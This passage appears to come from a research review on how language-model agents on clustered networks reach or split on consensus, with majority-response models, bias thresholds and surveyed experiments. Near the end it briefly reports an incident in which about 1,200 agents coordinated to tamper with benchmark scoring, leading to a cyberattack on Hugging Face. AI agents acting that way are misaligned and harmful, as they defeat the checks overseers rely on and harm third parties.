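At the two teams' ratio of 0.1, opposite majorities can last if β is above about 1.35. To keep 45 of 50 agents in agreement with their team, β has to reach about 1.7. Every model named in the table reaches that value, though Llama 3 70B only just does. The models that De Marzo and colleagues found unable to coordinate, such as Claude 3 Haiku, would not. If the assumptions hold, stronger models are better both at reaching a consensus and at keeping a split, because both depend on the tendency to follow the majority.

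The limits for the tanh curves are close to those for copying rules with the same slope. The 3-Majority curve has a midpoint slope of 1.5 and a limit of r = 1/7, or 0.143, compared with 0.136 for the matching tanh curve. Copying the majority of seven sampled neighbours gives a slope of about 2.2 and a limit of 0.27, compared with 0.26 for tanh. The steepness of the curve near an even division therefore seems to matter much more than its exact formula, which is reassuring because tanh only approximates what the models do.

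A steep curve also makes it easier for a split to form by chance. If both teams start with coin flips, a lead that they share grows by a factor of β per round, and leads in opposite directions grow by a factor of βu. At r = 0.1 and β = 3, these factors are 3 and 2.45. Both kinds of lead take over quickly, so the shared lead has few rounds to overtake the other. The chance of a split falls only like n^(−0.11) as teams grow, by the same rough reasoning as for 3-Majority. Teams a hundred times larger would be about 40% less likely to split, compared with 90% under 3-Majority.

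The formula's limit is somewhat too high for small teams. The formula uses the average opinion that agents see, but an agent with 20-odd neighbours will sometimes see more dissent than average, and under the tanh curve some of those agents will defect. A rough correction lowers the limit for β = 3 from 0.36 to about 0.33 if every agent has 20 links to teammates. The limit would probably be lower still if some agents had more cross-links than others.

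### How the number of neighbours changes the threshold

The formula treats β as a fixed property of the model. If β instead falls as an agent reads more answers, it depends on the agent's number of neighbours rather than the size of the population. In the demonstration with 150 Llama 3 70B agents, the whole group couldn't agree when everyone read everyone, but a subgroup of 25 agreed quickly. If the 150 agents were in a clustered network and each read about 25 others, β should be high enough for each cluster to settle on an answer. Giving agents fewer neighbours could therefore turn persistent disorder into local consensuses, though nobody seems to have tested this.

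For such models, extra cross-links also destabilise a split more than the formula implies. Each one raises r and, because it adds a neighbour, slightly lowers β, which reduces the highest r at which a split can persist. The second effect should be absent for models whose β stays constant, or for agents that receive the totals in their prompt.

Baumann and Starnini's results cause a more serious problem, because in their data the midpoint of the curve changes with the number of contacts. Suppose one team shares a post, the other doesn't, and r is 0.1, so that 9% of each agent's contacts are in the other team. If each agent has 22 contacts, those in the second team see 2 of them share the post, far below the threshold of around 30%, and continue not to share it. If every agent then had seven times as many links of each kind, r would still be 0.1, but an agent in the second team would see 14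 of its 154 contacts share the post. That is still 9%, but it is now within the 8–12% range where the model is as likely to share as not, so the second team would soon start sharing the post. The first team would keep sharing it, because nearly all of its members' contacts do. Under the tanh formula with a fixed β, the extra links would make no difference.

Agents in real networks also have different numbers of neighbours, so a single curve can't describe them all. When Baumann and Starnini replaced their measured curves with one average curve, the predicted share of agents that ended up sharing a post was off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average in networks with a few very well-connected agents, or hubs. The error was zero when every agent had the same number of neighbours. In the two teams of 50, most agents have between 15 and 30 neighbours, so a curve measured at 22 should be a fair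 approximation. A network with hubs would require measurements at several numbers of neighbours, including those of the hubs.

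## When one model's bias pulls every cluster to the same answer

The calculation with the tanh curve assumed that agents have no preference between the two answers, but agents that run the same model usually share one. If the model behind the two teams tends to read "next Friday" as the Friday of this week, it pushes both teams towards yes. Pushing both teams in the same direction also breaks a split most easily. A shared preference is therefore the strongest reason to expect that clusters of identical agents won't settle on different answers.

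### The case against network structure

Dhayalkar (2026) makes the most sweeping version of this argument in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. The study covers eight open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each agent gives its credence in a claim, the probability it assigns to the claim being true. Dhayalkar inserted an earlier answer, such as 35%, into a model's chat history, added a message giving another participant's number, and asked for an updated figure. Seven earlier answers, seven peer answers, four wordings and 45 claims make 8,820 exchanges per model. Adding 315 controls per model with no peer message brings the total for all eight models to 73,080.

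Classical averaging models require the new answer to lie between the two numbers the agent has seen. Depending on the model, 22–68% of updates fell outside that range. A model's answer also moves when the prompt only asks it to reconsider, with no peer involved, and a stricter count that allows for this puts 4–38% of updates outside the range. When the two numbers differed by at least 30 points, 5–24% of updates moved away from the peer's number.

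If two agents average each other's answers with equal weights, their mean stays the same, but in Dhayalkar's pairs the mean drifted. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, it rose by 23 points on true claims and 25 points on false ones, so the model was moving towards agreeing with the claim whether or not it was true. Llama 3.1 8B distinguished better between true and false claims, with the mean rising by 19 points on true ones and falling by 9 on false ones.

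Dhayalkar ran 640 populations of 12 real agents for eight rounds on complete, ring, star and small-world networks. Changing the network moved a model's final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Simulations with 10,000 agents replaced the models with a rule fitted to the measured exchanges. They covered 27 networks that differed in density and in algebraic connectivity, a standard measure of how well connected a network is. Neither property explained any of the variation in the final mean credence on its own. The starting mean and the share of agents with fixed opinions explained up to 23%, depending on the model. With four of the eight models, populations tended to end up confident in false claims.

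The drift only partly explains these outcomes. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B drifted slightly downwards on average across the fifteen false claims, yet more than 80% of their large simulations on false claims ended in belief. Those simulations used only two of the fifteen claims (that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use 10% of their brains), so the average over all fifteen is a poor predictor of how they ended.

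### Why clusters could still matter

Under majority rules, a split survives because an agent's 20 teammates outvote its two outsiders. In the 10,000-agent simulations, an agent never sees such a vote because it reads one randomly chosen neighbour per round. Its credence carries over between rounds, so several messages in a row can add up, but the rule doesn't count a majority.

*Biased Opinion Dynamics* (Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues, 2020) proves that the update rule can determine how strongly the network affects the time a favoured answer takes to spread. In its model, n agents start with the disfavoured answer and update one at a time. With probability α, the updating agent adopts the favoured answer regardless of its neighbours, and otherwise it follows its usual rule. Under the voter rule, the favoured answer takes over within order (1/α) n log n single updates on any network.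 Under full majority with α below one half, the expected time grows exponentially with the smallest number of neighbours any agent has. Dhayalkar's agents read one neighbour at a time, so they are closer to the voter case.

This kind of bias can also leave a split intact. Suppose one large team holds the favoured answer, another holds the disfavoured one, r is 0.1 and each agent has many neighbours. Under full majority, the second team keeps its answer until α reaches about 45%. At that point, outsiders and teammates who ignored their neighbours together make up half of the agents that each team member sees.

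Dhayalkar's networks also had no planted clusters. They were of three standard types (small-world networks, purely random networks and networks with hubs). The connectivity values start at zero, so at least one network had parts with no links between them. If even that gap didn't affect the final mean, the agreement must have come from the shared drift and not from communication.

Like an overall count of yes answers, the final mean can't distinguish a split from a population of undecided agents. Dhayalkar does label a run polarized when more than 20% of agents end below 0.33 and more than 20% above 0.67. That label would catch an even split, but it ignores where the two groups sit in the network, and the analysis of connectivity used the mean. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title, that on networks without clusters, the average opinion depends far more on the choice of model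 than on how the agents are connected.

In other simulations, up to 10% of agents kept a credence of 0.95 whatever they heard. These committed agents moved the final mean credence by at most 0.15, but the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 100% to zero for Llama. Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents split a population instead of winning it over.

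Part of this effect probably comes from the definition of consensus, which requires a standard deviation below 0.12. If 10% of agents stay at 0.95 and all the others agree on any credence below 0.55, the standard deviation is above 0.12. A run classed as "fragmented" may therefore have a united majority with a few holdouts. The number of polarized runs did not rise for Qwen2.5-3B, which fits this reading.

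### Networks can set the speed while bias sets the answer

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* that the network affects how quickly agents agree. They gave 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents a topic such as bitcoin, veganism or remote work, and assigned each one to start for, against or neutral. The agents exchanged written statements for 80 rounds, mostly on Erdős–Rényi networks, in which every possible link is equally likely. Another model then scored each statement.

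The agents usually came close to agreement, but their starting positions were a poor predictor of where they ended up. The classical forecast, a weighted average of the starting opinions, predicted the right outcome (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, about as often as guessing. In 150 further runs that began with large majorities, groups that started in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while groups that started against it tended to stay there. On veganism, the agents were biased in favour instead.

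The speed of agreement did follow the classical theory. Disagreement halves in about ln 2/(−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix that lists how much weight each agent gives to itself and its neighbours. In a network with two equal clusters, this is

λ₂ = w + (1 − w)(1 − r)/(1 + r),

where w is the weight on the agent's own last opinion. Yazici and colleagues told some agents to use a weight of 60% and others 80%. For the two teams at r = 0.1, the formula gives halving times of about 9 and 19 rounds. The teams could therefore disagree throughout a short job even if the model's bias would eventually bring them together.

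These agents were explicitly told to average, so their match with averaging theory is less surprising. When Yazici and colleagues removed the numerical weights from the prompts, the final disagreement roughly doubled.

A shared bias can make clusters agree without any contact between them. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted several classical models to discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control, using some networks generated by the stochastic block model. Adding a pull, shared by all agents, towards one opinion cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%, whereas adding a pull towards each agent's starting opinion hardly helped.

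Suppose two clusters start with different average opinions and have no links between them. Under the fitted weights, ignoring the small weight on starting opinions, the gap between the clusters would halve every 1.4 to 3.6 time steps, depending on the model and topic. Including that weight would leave a permanent gap of at most 12% of the original. The gap shrinks because each cluster moves towards the model's preferred opinion.

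This fitted model is linear, however, so it has no S-shaped majority response and can't produce the kind of lasting split described earlier. Adding the bias also barely improved predictions of how widely opinions varied, where a split would show up.

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of two clusters. In it, 25 agents, all running the same 7–8 billion parameter model, discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. In 36 runs, the network had two blocks of 13 and 12 agents, with r about 0.25. As a control, the same agents revised their opinions alone, seeing only their own previous text. The variance of opinions fell by 44% in the solo runs, almost all of it in the first revision, and by 82% on the block networks.

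Only one block run ended with a statistically significant difference between the blocks after correction for multiple tests. In that run, which used Llama agents discussing climate policy, the block averages differed by 1.08 on a scale from −1 to +1. Splits were rare, but the design also made them unlikely, because the two blocks started with almost the same average opinion and r was above the thresholds for both 3-Majority and 2-Choices.

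Across all the networks, every agent with a stance ended on the same side in 53 of 108 runs, and often they all held the most extreme position. Each population had started evenly balanced, so simple averaging would have left the agents near neutral. Fadel and colleagues did not test whether the groups moved towards the model's own position, so the agreement could have come from a shared bias or from a chance lead that conformity amplified.

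### How much bias a split can survive

To put both forces into the two-cluster model, let yes be the favoured answer and add a bias h to the response curve:

P(yes) = ½[1 + tanh(βv + h)],

where v is the average opinion among an agent's neighbours. If they are evenly divided, v is zero and the agent answers yes with probability ½(1 + tanh h). A bias of 0.3 makes this 65%, and a bias of 1 makes it 88%.

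Suppose team A answers yes, team B answers no, β is 3 and r is 0.1. Team A is safe because the bias supports its answer. For team B, with an average opinion of −s:

1. Team A is almost unanimous, so agents in B see an average opinion of (−s + 0.1)/1.1.
2. Team B holds its position if s = tanh(3(s − 0.1)/1.1 − h).
3. As h increases, the stable solution gets weaker and then disappears. This happens when the slope of the right-hand side equals 1, which gives s² = 1 − 1.1/3, or s ≈ 0.796.
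4. Putting this value back into the equation gives h = 3(0.796 − 0.1)/1.1 − artanh(0.796) ≈ 0.81.

A large cluster can therefore keep the disfavoured answer as long as an agent that sees evenly divided neighbours picks the favoured one less than about 83% of the time. At h = 0.5, where the agent picks it 73% of the time, about 49 of the 50 agents in team B would still answer no.

The level of agreement again gives little warning of a collapse, since about 45 of 50 agents still answer no just before the limit. Beyond the limit, the collapse starts slowly. At h = 1, the expected number of no answers in team B falls from 50 to 47, 46, 44, 41, 37, 25 and then 4 over seven rounds.

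Much of team B's vulnerability to bias comes from its links to the other team. Without them, team B could hold the disfavoured answer until h reached about 1.30, which corresponds to a 93% preference. The same limit applies if both teams answer no, because neither then receives any yes answers from the other. A bias strong enough to end a split between the teams can therefore still leave a whole population on the answer its model disfavours.

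The limit depends strongly on the majority force β:

| β | Largest h at which team B can keep the disfavoured answer (r = 0.1) | Chance that an agent picks the favoured answer when its neighbours are evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 51% |
| 1.7 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 1.9 | 0.19 | 59% |
| 2.2 | 0.34 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 83% |
| 3.5 | 1.13 | 91% |

Suppose the model picks the Friday of this week 70% of the time when neighbours are evenly divided, so that h is 0.42. The split would then survive among agents with β = 3 but not among agents with β = 2.2. At β = 1.5, almost any preference would end it. At very large β, the split would end only if the bias made agents choose the favoured answer when just 9% of their neighbours held it.

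These limits apply to a split that already exists, but a much smaller bias can stop one from forming. If each agent has a 65% chance of first answering yes, a team of 50 starts with a majority for no only about 1% of the time. That majority must also be large enough to grow against the bias. At β = 3, a team without cross-links would need about 29 no answers, which would happen roughly once in a thousand times. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents (2020)* reports the same kind of threshold for the majority rule on a single network, where the preferred opinion takes over only if enough agents hold it at the start.

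A split between biased agents is therefore more likely to come from different evidence, instructions or histories than from chance.

### Biases that appear only in groups

Asking one agent for its opinion may not reveal which answer a group will favour. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), randomly paired agents choose between two words and score points when they match. Each agent remembers up to five of its recent interactions. Across eleven word pairs and four models, interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. Llama agents, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

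*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) traces this effect to memory. Initially neutral agents can respond unevenly once they have a mixed history of successes and failures. The bias used in the two-cluster model should therefore be measured in agents that have seen their neighbours' answers and, where possible, have a realistic history.

Larger groups also choose more predictably. Flint and colleagues found that above a critical size, every population that reached consensus chose the same word. The critical size ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs ended on "African" at four increasing population sizes. Two isolated clusters of equal size would therefore reach different answers about 47%, 40%, 4% and 0% of the time, if they behaved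 like separate populations of these sizes.

Flint and colleagues' theory gives two reasons why the favoured word always wins in a large population. In some cases, consensus on the other word is unstable, so a few deviations can start a switch, and even an isolated large cluster could not hold that word for long. In other cases, both consensuses are stable, and the favoured word wins because a neutral start leads to it. Two clusters with different histories could then hold different words. Passaro and colleagues used response rules from the same models and found that the same word usually won on every type of network. Those runs began from a neutral start, so the result is compatible with either case.

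### Which questions leave room for a split

Whether a shared bias pulls every cluster to the same answer depends on its size relative to the majority force. The easiest way to measure the bias is to show an agent evenly divided neighbours many times, shuffling the order of the options. If the agent picks the favoured answer with probability p, the bias is h = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)).

Clusters are least likely to settle on different answers when a question has a familiar factual answer, because copies of the same model tend to give the same answer, whether it is a fact or a myth. Well-known political and social controversies also seem unlikely to divide the clusters. People disagree about these topics, but the agents in the studies by Yazici, Probine and their colleagues moved towards opinions that depended on the topic and the model.

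Clusters settling on different answers is more plausible for arbitrary conventions, such as which of two meaningless labels to use. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), populations of GPT-4o agents that start with no preference reach consensus on one label because random sampling breaks the tie. Two separate clusters could therefore settle on different labels.

Models can still be biased when they have a free choice. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that language models asked to pick a car brand named Toyota 92% of the time, while the most common human answer, Ford, accounted for 29%. If we treat this as a choice between Toyota and everything else, h is about 1.22, which is above every limit in the table. The models' choice of city was much more even, with 45% for Tokyo and 39% for Paris. Between those two cities alone, h is about 0.07, so a split at r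 = 0.1 could survive if β were 1.7 or higher. Two teams naming a test server could plausibly settle on different names if they used cities, but probably not if they used car brands.

Two teams can also settle on different answers to an ambiguous question, such as what "next Friday" means or whether a borderline complaint counts as urgent, when the wording gives the model little reason to prefer either answer. The bias in these cases depends as much on the exact prompt as on the topic, so a sentence added to both teams' instructions could create a strong shared preference.

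### Clusters that run different models

If two clusters run different models, bias may push them toward different answers. Flint and colleagues found that, when choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his". The models' initial preferences were almost identical, so testing agents individually would not have revealed this difference.

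A split survives many more cross-links when the clusters have opposite biases than when they share one. At β = 3, the highest r for a stable split was 0.36 without bias, or about seven cross-links per agent. If both clusters have a 65% preference for the same answer, the limit falls to about 0.23, or just under five cross-links. If each has a 65% preference for a different answer, the limit rises to about 0.49, or nearly ten.

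Models can also differ in how strongly they hold on to an answer. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label assigned to its model, then let randomly chosen pairs interact. In populations of 12 larger and 12 smaller models from the same family, the larger model's label won 67–83% of the time. When three similar-sized models from different families competed, the winning label was close to random. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the larger models' advantage to a stronger tendency to repeat the majority label in their memory.

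The experiment used well-mixed populations, so it can't show whether clusters would keep different labels. It does suggest that if there were too many cross-links, a cluster of smaller models, which have a weaker majority response, would probably lose its answer first.

Mixed groups may also be slower to agree. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that groups running one model converged faster and more predictably than mixed groups, where some agents had much more influence than others. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that central agents in star and hierarchical networks tended to side with agents running the same model. If two clusters ran different models and their agents did this too, each link between the clusters would have less influence than a link within one. Giving neighbours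 outside the cluster half the weight of those inside has the same average effect as halving r.

Clusters that run the same model can also differ if their prompts or writing styles differ. In Dhayalkar's simulations, where only the phrasing of peers' estimates changed, the final mean for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.30 when peers sounded certain and 0.61 when they hedged. Two teams with the same model and evidence could therefore drift towards different answers if one writes confidently and the other hedges.

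A designer can test whether different models are causing a split by swapping the models between clusters and running the system repeatedly, starting with empty memories each time. If each answer moves with its model, the models' biases are the likely cause. If each cluster keeps its original answer, the cause is more likely to be the clusters' instructions or evidence. If the answers vary from run to run, chance and conformity are enough to explain the split.

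## Language-model agents on clustered networks: experiments and deployed systems

The clearest evidence that language-model agents settle on different local answers comes from a game in which the answers are meaningless letters. The agents start with no preference between the letters, so no shared bias leads every cluster to choose the same one. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran this game 432 times on networks of 16 agents, and more letters remained in use on the clustered networks than on the others.

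### Sixteen agents and ten letters

The game is a version of the naming game, a standard model of how a population comes to share a word without a central authority. Each agent is a copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash with exactly three neighbours. In each round, the program picks one link at random, and the two agents it connects each choose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt shows its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions, including both letters and whether they matched. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise the agent's own score and doesn't mention group-wide agreement. In 2,000 test prompts with no history, the model chose all ten letters about equally often.

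An agent's clustering coefficient is the fraction of its pairs of neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. The average coefficient is between 0.37 and 0.50 in four of the eight networks and between 0 and 0.25 in the other four. The more clustered networks also have longer paths between agents. Each combination of network and memory length had 18 runs of 1,600 rounds, so each agent made about 200 choices.

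The number of letters in use fell quickly on all the networks. After about 200 rounds, at least half of the runs were down to three letters or fewer, but only a minority had reached a single letter. More letters survived to the end on the more clustered networks, and a longer memory increased that number on both types of network.

| Memory (interactions) | Rounds to settle, less clustered networks | Rounds to settle, more clustered networks | Matching choices in the last 50 rounds, less clustered | Matching choices in the last 50 rounds, more clustered |
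|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 482 | 284 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 615 | 190 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

A run counts as settled once the number of letters in use stays no more than half a letter above its final level, so a run can settle without reaching agreement. With a memory of 10, runs on the more clustered networks settled after 190 rounds, or about 24 choices per agent. Runs on the less clustered networks took 615 rounds to settle but ended with fewer letters in use.

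Memory probably matters because an agent with a memory of 10 interactions bases its choice on a larger sample of its neighbours' letters than an agent with a memory of 2. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the agents' choices fitted a rule called fictitious play, in which an agent picks the letter that its partners chose most often in the interactions it remembers. A rule of repeating whichever letters had earned the most points fitted less well.

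We can see the effect in the most clustered of the eight networks, whose published statistics match a ring of four groups of four. Two members of each group are linked only to their groupmates, and the other two each have one link to a neighbouring group, so r is 0.2. If two neighbouring groups have settled on different letters, a member on the border meets the outside letter in a third of its interactions. With a memory of 2, its own group's letter has a clear majority in its memory only 44% of the time. With a memory of 5 or 10, this rises to about 79%. The calculation treats the remembered interactions as independent, which is only roughly right, but it is consistent with the long settling time of the more clustered networks when memory was shortest.

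Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that different clusters settled on different letters. The evidence is indirect but fairly convincing. If two adjacent groups in the ring used one letter and the other two used another, 2 of the network's 24 links would always produce a mismatch, and 92% of interactions would match. The observed match rates on the more clustered networks were between 89% and 94%, about what we would expect if mismatches occurred only on the borders between clusters.

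The agents that connected different parts of a network also coordinated worst. Betweenness measures how many of the shortest paths between other agents pass through a given agent. An agent whose betweenness was 0.1 above its network's average had a success rate about 7 percentage points lower with a memory of 10, and about 5 points lower with a memory of 2. Higher betweenness went with lower success in all eight networks. Agents whose neighbours were linked to one another did better than average, and this advantage grew with memory.

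Mehdizadeh and Hilbert attribute the penalty to the conflicting letters that bridge agents remember, but some of it would occur even without those memories. If one of an agent's three links goes to a group that uses a different letter, the agent will fail in a third of its interactions even if it always uses its own group's letter.

To check whether other models would behave similarly, they took 240 of Gemini's decisions from rounds 100 to 200, when several letters were usually still competing, and gave the same histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini 95.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 94.2%, compared with 10% expected by chance. The models therefore seem to follow a similar rule, but small differences could add up over 200 choices per agent, and neither of the other two models played a complete game.

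The small size of the networks is a more serious limitation. With 16 agents and three links per agent, a cluster has only about four members. Larger clusters should keep a letter for longer, according to the theory of majority rules, but they may also be less likely to end up with different letters. The agents also met one neighbour at a time, whereas agents in the two teams of 50 see all their neighbours' answers at once.

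### Much larger networks without planted clusters

Passaro and colleagues ran a similar game with 1,000 to 100,000 agents, which nearly always reached global consensus. The agents follow response rules extracted from four language models, rather than calling the models themselves. Each agent has a memory of five interactions and chooses between two words. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus on every type of network. Giving each agent only four neighbours made consensus up to 12 times slower than letting all agents interact with each other, but didn't prevent it.

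These networks, like Dhayalkar's, have no planted clusters. Each agent's number of neighbours is fixed but the links are otherwise random, so there are few groups whose members could outvote their neighbours outside the group.

Local agreement still formed for a while. To test the effect of fixed neighbours, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every interaction, which changed each agent's neighbours but not how many it had. Consensus typically came 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases. They infer that lasting neighbourhoods sustain local agreements that conflict with the rest of the population. On networks without clusters, such agreements delay consensus but rarely prevent it.

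Two other differences from the 16-agent experiment could explain the contrast. The models favoured one word in most pairs, such as "she" and "he", but had no bias among the ten letters. A choice between two words also allows less fragmentation than a choice among ten letters.

Baumann and Starnini raise another concern, that studies applying response rules to networks assume an agent's position doesn't affect how it responds. Their own agents' responses changed with the number of contacts they had. The assumption seems safer in a naming game, because the prompt shows the last five interactions however many neighbours an agent has.

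### Two camps with different amounts of contact

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) ran the experiment closest to the two teams of 50. They gave 100 agents the statement that the Ship of Theseus remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. In the balanced version, 50 agents start out strongly agreeing and 50 strongly disagreeing. Every agent then debates one randomly chosen neighbour in each of 100 iterations. After reading the neighbour's argument, the agent can accept it and move one step closer to the neighbour's opinion on a seven-point scale, reject it and move one step away, or ignore it.

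The network generator's homophily setting, h, controls how strongly agents prefer to link to others in their own camp. For two camps of equal size, the expected cross-link share is 1 − h, so r = (1 − h)/h. Cau and colleagues used five values of h and two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, with ten runs per setting. They also ran a version in which an agent sees how opinions are distributed among all its neighbours, as the members of the two teams do.

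| h | Approximate r | Llama, argument only | Llama, with neighbours' opinions | Gemma, with neighbours' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all links cross | Quick shift towards agreeing | Shift towards agreeing | Shift towards agreeing |
| 0.25 | 3 | Quick shift towards agreeing | Shift towards agreeing | Shift towards agreeing |
| 0.5 | 1 | Slower shift towards agreeing | Shift towards agreeing | Most strongly agree, many still disagree |
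| 0.75 | 0.33 | Slower shift towards agreeing | Agreement dominates | Both extremes remain |
| 1 | Close to 0 | Several opinions coexist | Both camps remain, with some movement to the middle | Camps stay close to 50–50 |

The table omits Gemma agents that saw only one argument at a time because they hardly ever changed their answers at any value of h. The population stayed close to 50–50 even at h = 0, where almost every agent disagreed with all its neighbours, so clustering can't have caused the split to last. It lasted because the agents so rarely changed their answers, which will preserve a split on any network.

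The Gemma runs in which agents were given their neighbours' opinions are better evidence for local consensus, because the agents did respond to their neighbours. Whether both camps survived depended on how many links connected them. At r = 0.33, both extreme opinions remained after 100 iterations. A split at this ratio would not last under 3-Majority but could survive under full majority.

The Llama agents' shared preference for agreeing seems to have outweighed most of the network's effect. In a version with 10 agreeing agents and 90 disagreeing ones, the agreeing side became dominant at every h up to 0.75 when agents saw their neighbours' opinions. With Gemma, the disagreeing majority shrank substantially only at h = 0.

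Opinions in Llama's camps shifted at h = 1, which implies that at least a few links crossed between the camps, although complete homophily should mean there are none. The published procedure leaves two agents unchanged if they already hold the same opinion, so two completely separate camps that each start unanimous could never shift. The crossing links probably date from the small connected group of agents that the generator starts with. The result at h = 1 is therefore evidence about a very small r, and about how slowly opinions spread through a few links.

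Cau and colleagues generated only one network for each value of h, so a difference in results between two values could partly reflect where a few well-connected agents happened to be. They also used only one topic. Their rule that a rejected argument pushes an agent further away may help keep the camps apart.

### When agents meet only those who already agree

Clusters can also form during a run if a program chooses which agents interact. Saab and Abdallah tested this in a naming game with ten agents and ten artificial labels. Their program reads the probability each agent gives each label, then pairs agents with similar preferences. As the preferences of groups that favour different labels diverge, the program stops pairing agents from different groups.

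In one version, the program paired all ten agents, drawn from four models, in every round and chose the pairs to make partners as similar as possible. None of the 27 runs reached full agreement. In nine of them agents had no memory, and a lack of memory prevented consensus under every pairing rule, but the other 18 runs did not reach full agreement either.

Populations of only Qwen2.5-32B agents give a cleaner comparison because a mix of models can't explain the result. With similarity-based pairing, these agents never reached full agreement in 126 runs with memory, even though every agent took part in every round. With other pairing rules, including random pairing, they reached stable agreement in all 18 comparable settings. Saab and Abdallah also ran mixed populations of 20 and 50 agents, which did not reach full agreement in any of six settings with similarity-based pairing.

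The effect depends on the model. With TinyLlama, a much smaller model, 45 of the 189 similarity-based runs ended in agreement. Groups stay apart only if their preferences diverge before shared experience brings them together.

The pattern also appeared when six Qwen2.5-7B agents exchanged answers to real exam questions for 20 rounds. On 100 hard questions, the agents still disagreed at the end of 74% of runs with similarity-based pairing, compared with 58% of runs with random pairing. Accuracy was about one third in both cases.

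These networks have no fixed r, since their links change with the agents' answers. The experiment is relevant to systems that recommend contacts or route messages by similarity, because they could create clusters that their designers did not plan.

### A consensus task that sparse networks fail

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, explicitly asked groups of agents to agree on one answer while talking only to their neighbours. As part of MAFBench, their benchmark for multi-agent software, they tested groups of 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents on several types of network, using the same model throughout. Only the fully connected network reached consensus consistently, taking three rounds at every size.

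The other types included small-world networks, which have dense neighbourhoods and a few long-range links, and scale-free networks, which have hubs. A small-world group of four also succeeded, but its three-round limit implies that every agent was linked to every other, so it isn't an exception.

The same agents did well on a task that needed only local information. When neighbours had to choose different colours, groups of 100 agents succeeded 98% of the time on the small-world network and 97% on the scale-free one. Problems with following instructions or exchanging messages therefore don't fully explain why the agents failed to reach consensus.

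Orogat and colleagues report persistent fragmentation on the sparse networks and attribute the failures to fragmented clusters that cannot merge, but the design does not establish that merging is impossible. The round limit was 2D + 1, where D is the largest number of steps between any two agents. With 100 agents, this allowed 11 rounds on the scale-free network and 15 on the small-world one. A message could cross the network in that time if agents kept forwarding it, but local majorities may need longer to merge. A population that would have agreed by round 30 counts as a failure, as does one with 99 agreeing agents and one dissenter. Each configuration also ran only once.

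### The experiment still missing

No published experiment seems to have placed language-model agents on a planted two-cluster network and varied r. Fadel and colleagues used two blocks, but with only one r, about 0.25, and nearly identical starting opinions. Cau and colleagues varied the amount of contact, but tested no values between close to zero and 0.33. The thresholds for 3-Majority and 2-Choices lie in that gap, as do the predicted thresholds for several models with a measured majority force.

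An experimenter could test this directly by giving two teams of 50 agents opposite answers to a neutral question, then raising r in small steps from 0.05 to 0.5 to see where the split fails. For a model with a majority force of 2.2, the tanh calculation predicts that the split will fail near r = 0.26. For models that follow even weak majorities, such as Claude Opus 4.8, the split should survive across the whole range. A single run of 200 rounds would require 20,000 model calls at each value of r.

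Until someone does this, there is reasonably good evidence that clusters of language-model agents can hold different answers, but only calculations support any particular threshold.

### Coding assistants and large agent teams

Copying can produce a local consensus in a deployed system only if agents see their neighbours' answers to a common question and revise their own more than once. The links between agents also need to last, and most need to be within clusters. Many current systems don't meet these conditions.

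Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenHands can hand parts of a job to sub-agents. Orogat and colleagues describe this structure as a tree in which agents communicate only to delegate work and return results. Sub-agents don't read one another's answers, so they have no majority to follow. Sub-agents on different branches could still make incompatible assumptions, for example about a date format, but this would be because they worked separately or received different instructions.

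General-purpose frameworks give developers more freedom. In LangGraph, a developer defines which agents can pass information to which. CrewAI assigns roles and lets agents delegate to one another. In Concordia, a simulation framework, all communication goes through a central "game master", which makes the network a star. According to Orogat and colleagues, existing frameworks have no built-in support for repeated exchanges between peers on an arbitrary network, so a developer who wanted two densely linked teams would have to build that support.

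Large agent teams are more likely to develop such exchanges. Passaro and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents coordinated projects to tamper with the scoring of the benchmark they were working on, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. With this many agents, each one is unlikely to read everything the others write. Agents working on the same project could plausibly form a cluster, but message totals alone can't show whether they did.

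### Debates with few links

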